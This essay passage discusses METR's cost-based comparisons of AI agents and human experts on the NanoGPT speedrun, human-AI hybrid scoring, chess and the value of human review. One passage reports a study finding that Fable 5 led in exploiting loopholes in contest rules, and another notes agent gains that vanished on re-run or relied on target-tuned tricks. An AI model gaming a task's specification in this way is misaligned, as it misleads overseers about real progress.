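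METR estimated expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time in 82 steps from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR asked two leading contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. They reported a total of 142 hours for a combined improvement of 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. Combining the two gave roughly 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

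METR then had six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, try to improve on a record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and computing over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it re-ran their solutions, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, improved on the record by about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human labour would have improved on it by about 4%.

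These horizons depend heavily on the price of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true price could easily be higher than $2,500. The six records took from about 4 to 53 hours per 1%. One contributor had also spent some 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas over a year in which he set 18 records. That adds 28 hours per record, more than the 24 hours the two contributors reported on average for the six. Counting that time would roughly double the price of human progress and lengthen the agents' horizons.

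Other omissions make the agents look better than they were. The speedrun's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's was fit to add to the project. Some of the rest came from tricks tuned so closely to the target that they would be useless elsewhere. The usable gains were therefore around 0.9% and 0.5%, which people could have produced for about $2,250 and $1,250. The agents' costs also exclude the time the maintainer spent sorting good changes from bad, a form of the review labour shown to be expensive in earlier sections.

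Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, and METR thinks agents would have run fewer of them with a better set-up. It doubts that this would have changed the horizons dramatically, because the agents had mostly run out of good ideas. The starting point already contained some AI-made improvements, which left fewer for the agents to find. These results come from one task with a clear score and quick feedback, so they may overstate how well agents would do at research in general.

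### Results with newer models

METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder pointed out. Some evidence on those models comes from a different branch of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and lets entrants change only the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and some related settings.

In May 2026, two agents using older models beat the human record there, and Opus 4.7 lowered it from 2,990 steps to 2,930, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Together they used about 14,000 hours of high-end chip time, which would cost $42,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Beating the record therefore did not necessarily make the agents better value than people.

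Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 later runs by 18 models. Fable 5 came first with 2,726 steps, followed by Opus 5 with 2,920. Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's study, reached 3,018. Fable 5 reached 3,010 after one day and kept improving for almost nine days, while Sonnet 5 improved only from 3,120 to 3,105 over two days. The curve for Fable 5, the newer model, may therefore flatten later, which would matter more than a faster start. But the runs differed in length, and without their costs or a matching human curve, nobody can convert these results into expenditure horizons.

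A more capable agent may need more careful checking. In July 2026, researchers had Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 compete in a similar contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Their paper, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, found that Fable 5 led both in speed and in exploiting loopholes in the rules.

METR (2026) has since tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which did well on a budget version of the NanoGPT task and was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at work that is easy to verify. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

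### How to score a hybrid

None of these studies measured people and agents working together at different budgets. METR drew a hypothetical hybrid curve above the human-only and AI-only curves, reasoning that people who use AI efficiently can always fall back on whichever option is better. It also cited its 2025 trial, in which developers were slower with AI, as evidence that people do not always use AI efficiently.

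METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script comes closest to measuring a hybrid curve. It tracked people's progress with AI over eight hours but had no matching curve for people alone or AI alone.

METR's note on metrics recommends scoring a hybrid in the same ways as an agent, but warns that many comparisons with people stop being useful if the hybrid beats them at every budget. There is then no finite expenditure horizon, because there is no budget at which people catch up. A time horizon also fails once the hybrid passes every human benchmark, and the saving before switching back to people is uninformative if switching back is never worthwhile. The same problems arise when an agent alone beats people at every budget.

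METR identifies one human-based measure that still works, which is the cost for people to reach a given score divided by the cost for the hybrid to reach it. In the website example, finding a third of the improvements costs engineers 2.3 times as much as the best plan does, but finding 71% of them costs only 1.2 times as much. A single ratio can therefore mislead unless the researcher also reports the target score. The measure also can't be used for targets that people have never achieved, because there is no human cost to compare with.

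The choice of score affects how large any synergy looks. METR observes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. If AI alone succeeds 99% of the time and a hybrid 99.9%, the gain is less than one percentage point, but the hybrid fails a tenth as often.

These comparisons with people all measure augmentation. To test for synergy, researchers would have to compare the hybrid with the better of the human alone and the agent alone at each budget.

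### What happened in chess

Chess is the best-known case of synergy that later faded. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the following year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed teams to use any combination of people and machines. Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay that teams of people and computers beat even the strongest machines playing alone. The winners, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers, were unusually good at deciding which positions the machines should examine.

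So synergy lasted for at least eight years after a machine beat the best human player. This is more encouraging than the average result in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where hybrids usually did worse than AI alone when the AI was better than people. But the amateurs had practised with their engines, could test a move before playing it, and needed only to spot where the computer was likely to go wrong, not to outplay it.

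As chess engines improved, they made fewer mistakes for a human partner to correct. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, almost all games are now draws. Another likely reason for the draws is that chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so a partner can't improve on a move that is already good enough to hold the draw.

Chess is a poor guide to the timetable for other work. It has fixed rules, a board that shows everything relevant, and undisputed results, so an engine can play millions of practice games without a person to judge who won. People may remain useful for longer in work that lacks these features, though not necessarily forever.

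### How fast AI alone is improving

AI working alone has improved much faster on some kinds of paid work than it did in chess. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

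An improvement of that size can make a hybrid worthwhile while people are still needed. Suppose a professional charges $300 for a project, the AI's draft costs almost nothing, and reviewing it takes 27% as long as doing the project, as in GDPval. Suppose also that reviewers catch every bad draft and professionals always succeed when they redo one.

| AI's success rate | Cost with review and redoing | When review beats AI alone |
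|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $374 | Never worth using, since a professional alone costs $300 |
| 41.3% | $257 | If an error costs more than about $440 |
| 90% | $111 | If an error costs more than about $1,110 |
| 99% | $84 | If an error costs more than about $8,400 |

When the AI's success rate is 2.5%, the client should hire the professional alone. At 41.3%, the hybrid is cheaper than the professional and just as accurate. As the success rate approaches 100%, the hybrid gets even cheaper, but so few drafts need correcting that it is worth paying for only where mistakes are very expensive. Mistakes probably have to be more expensive than this estimate implies, because real reviewers miss some errors, and perhaps a larger share when errors are rare.

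In diagnosis, AI alone may already be well ahead of general doctors. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

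Those figures compare AI alone with people alone, but they also limit how much a hybrid that chose between the two diagnoses could add. If the mistakes were independent, then in 100 very hard cases the physician would be right and the AI wrong in about 6, and the reverse would be true in about 53. To improve on the AI, the physician would have to overrule it in some of those 6 cases while accepting its diagnosis in nearly all of the 53. For the emergency cases, the corresponding numbers would be about 9 and 42. Specialists would do better than generalists, and a physician examining a real patient may notice something missing from a simulated case.

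AI progress shows little sign of slowing. Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizons of public models on METR's tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models are improving roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A hybrid that had synergy a year ago may therefore have lost it, and when people double-count evidence they share with the AI, a stronger AI can make the team perform worse.

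### What people may go on adding

One argument for lasting synergy is that people know things the AI does not. The developers in METR's first trial had years of unwritten knowledge about their projects. But firms can record meetings, connect agents to their files and let an agent ask when something is missing. If the answer is a fact, such as whether an oven is idle in the afternoon, the person has to supply it only once. People's advantage should last longer where the relevant facts keep changing, or where people need to see the options before deciding what they want. Even then, a few minutes of someone's time might be enough for a task that used to take a day.

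Responsibility is a different kind of reason to keep a person in the workflow. Patients, courts and clients may insist that a named person answer for a decision, and the law may require a signature. Such a requirement can keep a person involved for as long as it lasts, but it does not create synergy. If a doctor signs 100 AI diagnoses without changing any, accuracy stays the same. A hospital or an insurer could also accept liability for the AI's errors without anyone reviewing each case, if the law allowed it.

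The evidence for lasting human value looks strongest for tasks that are hard to specify or check. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and maths because a computer can mark the answers, which it can't do for the choice of a research question. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and no model met its standard for employees.

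However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, though from a lower level. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which also depend on people's judgments of finished work, rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. Even when a model falls short of an employee's standard, the two together may not beat the employee alone. For now, these results are better evidence that AI alone is not ready for such work than that hybrids will keep an advantage.

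Better agents may also change which part of the job people do. METR (2026) describes a three-person game meant to simulate research with far more capable agents. Players spent their time understanding results when tasks were well within the agents' ability, and checking the work when tasks were near the limit of that ability. The game's organiser calculated that if a 17-fold increase in agents' time horizon made researchers three times as productive, productivity would grow roughly as the horizon to the power of 0.39, so each doubling of the horizon would make researchers about 31% faster. These figures are speculative, but they fit the idea that human attention becomes the bottleneck as agents take over more of the work.

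If people's main job becomes checking AI output, the value of a hybrid depends on whether they can still find the errors. Chess players could see from the results when human help stopped winning games. A firm whose work is hard to check has no such clear results, so it could keep paying reviewers who no longer improve anything, or dismiss reviewers who were still catching its worst mistakes.
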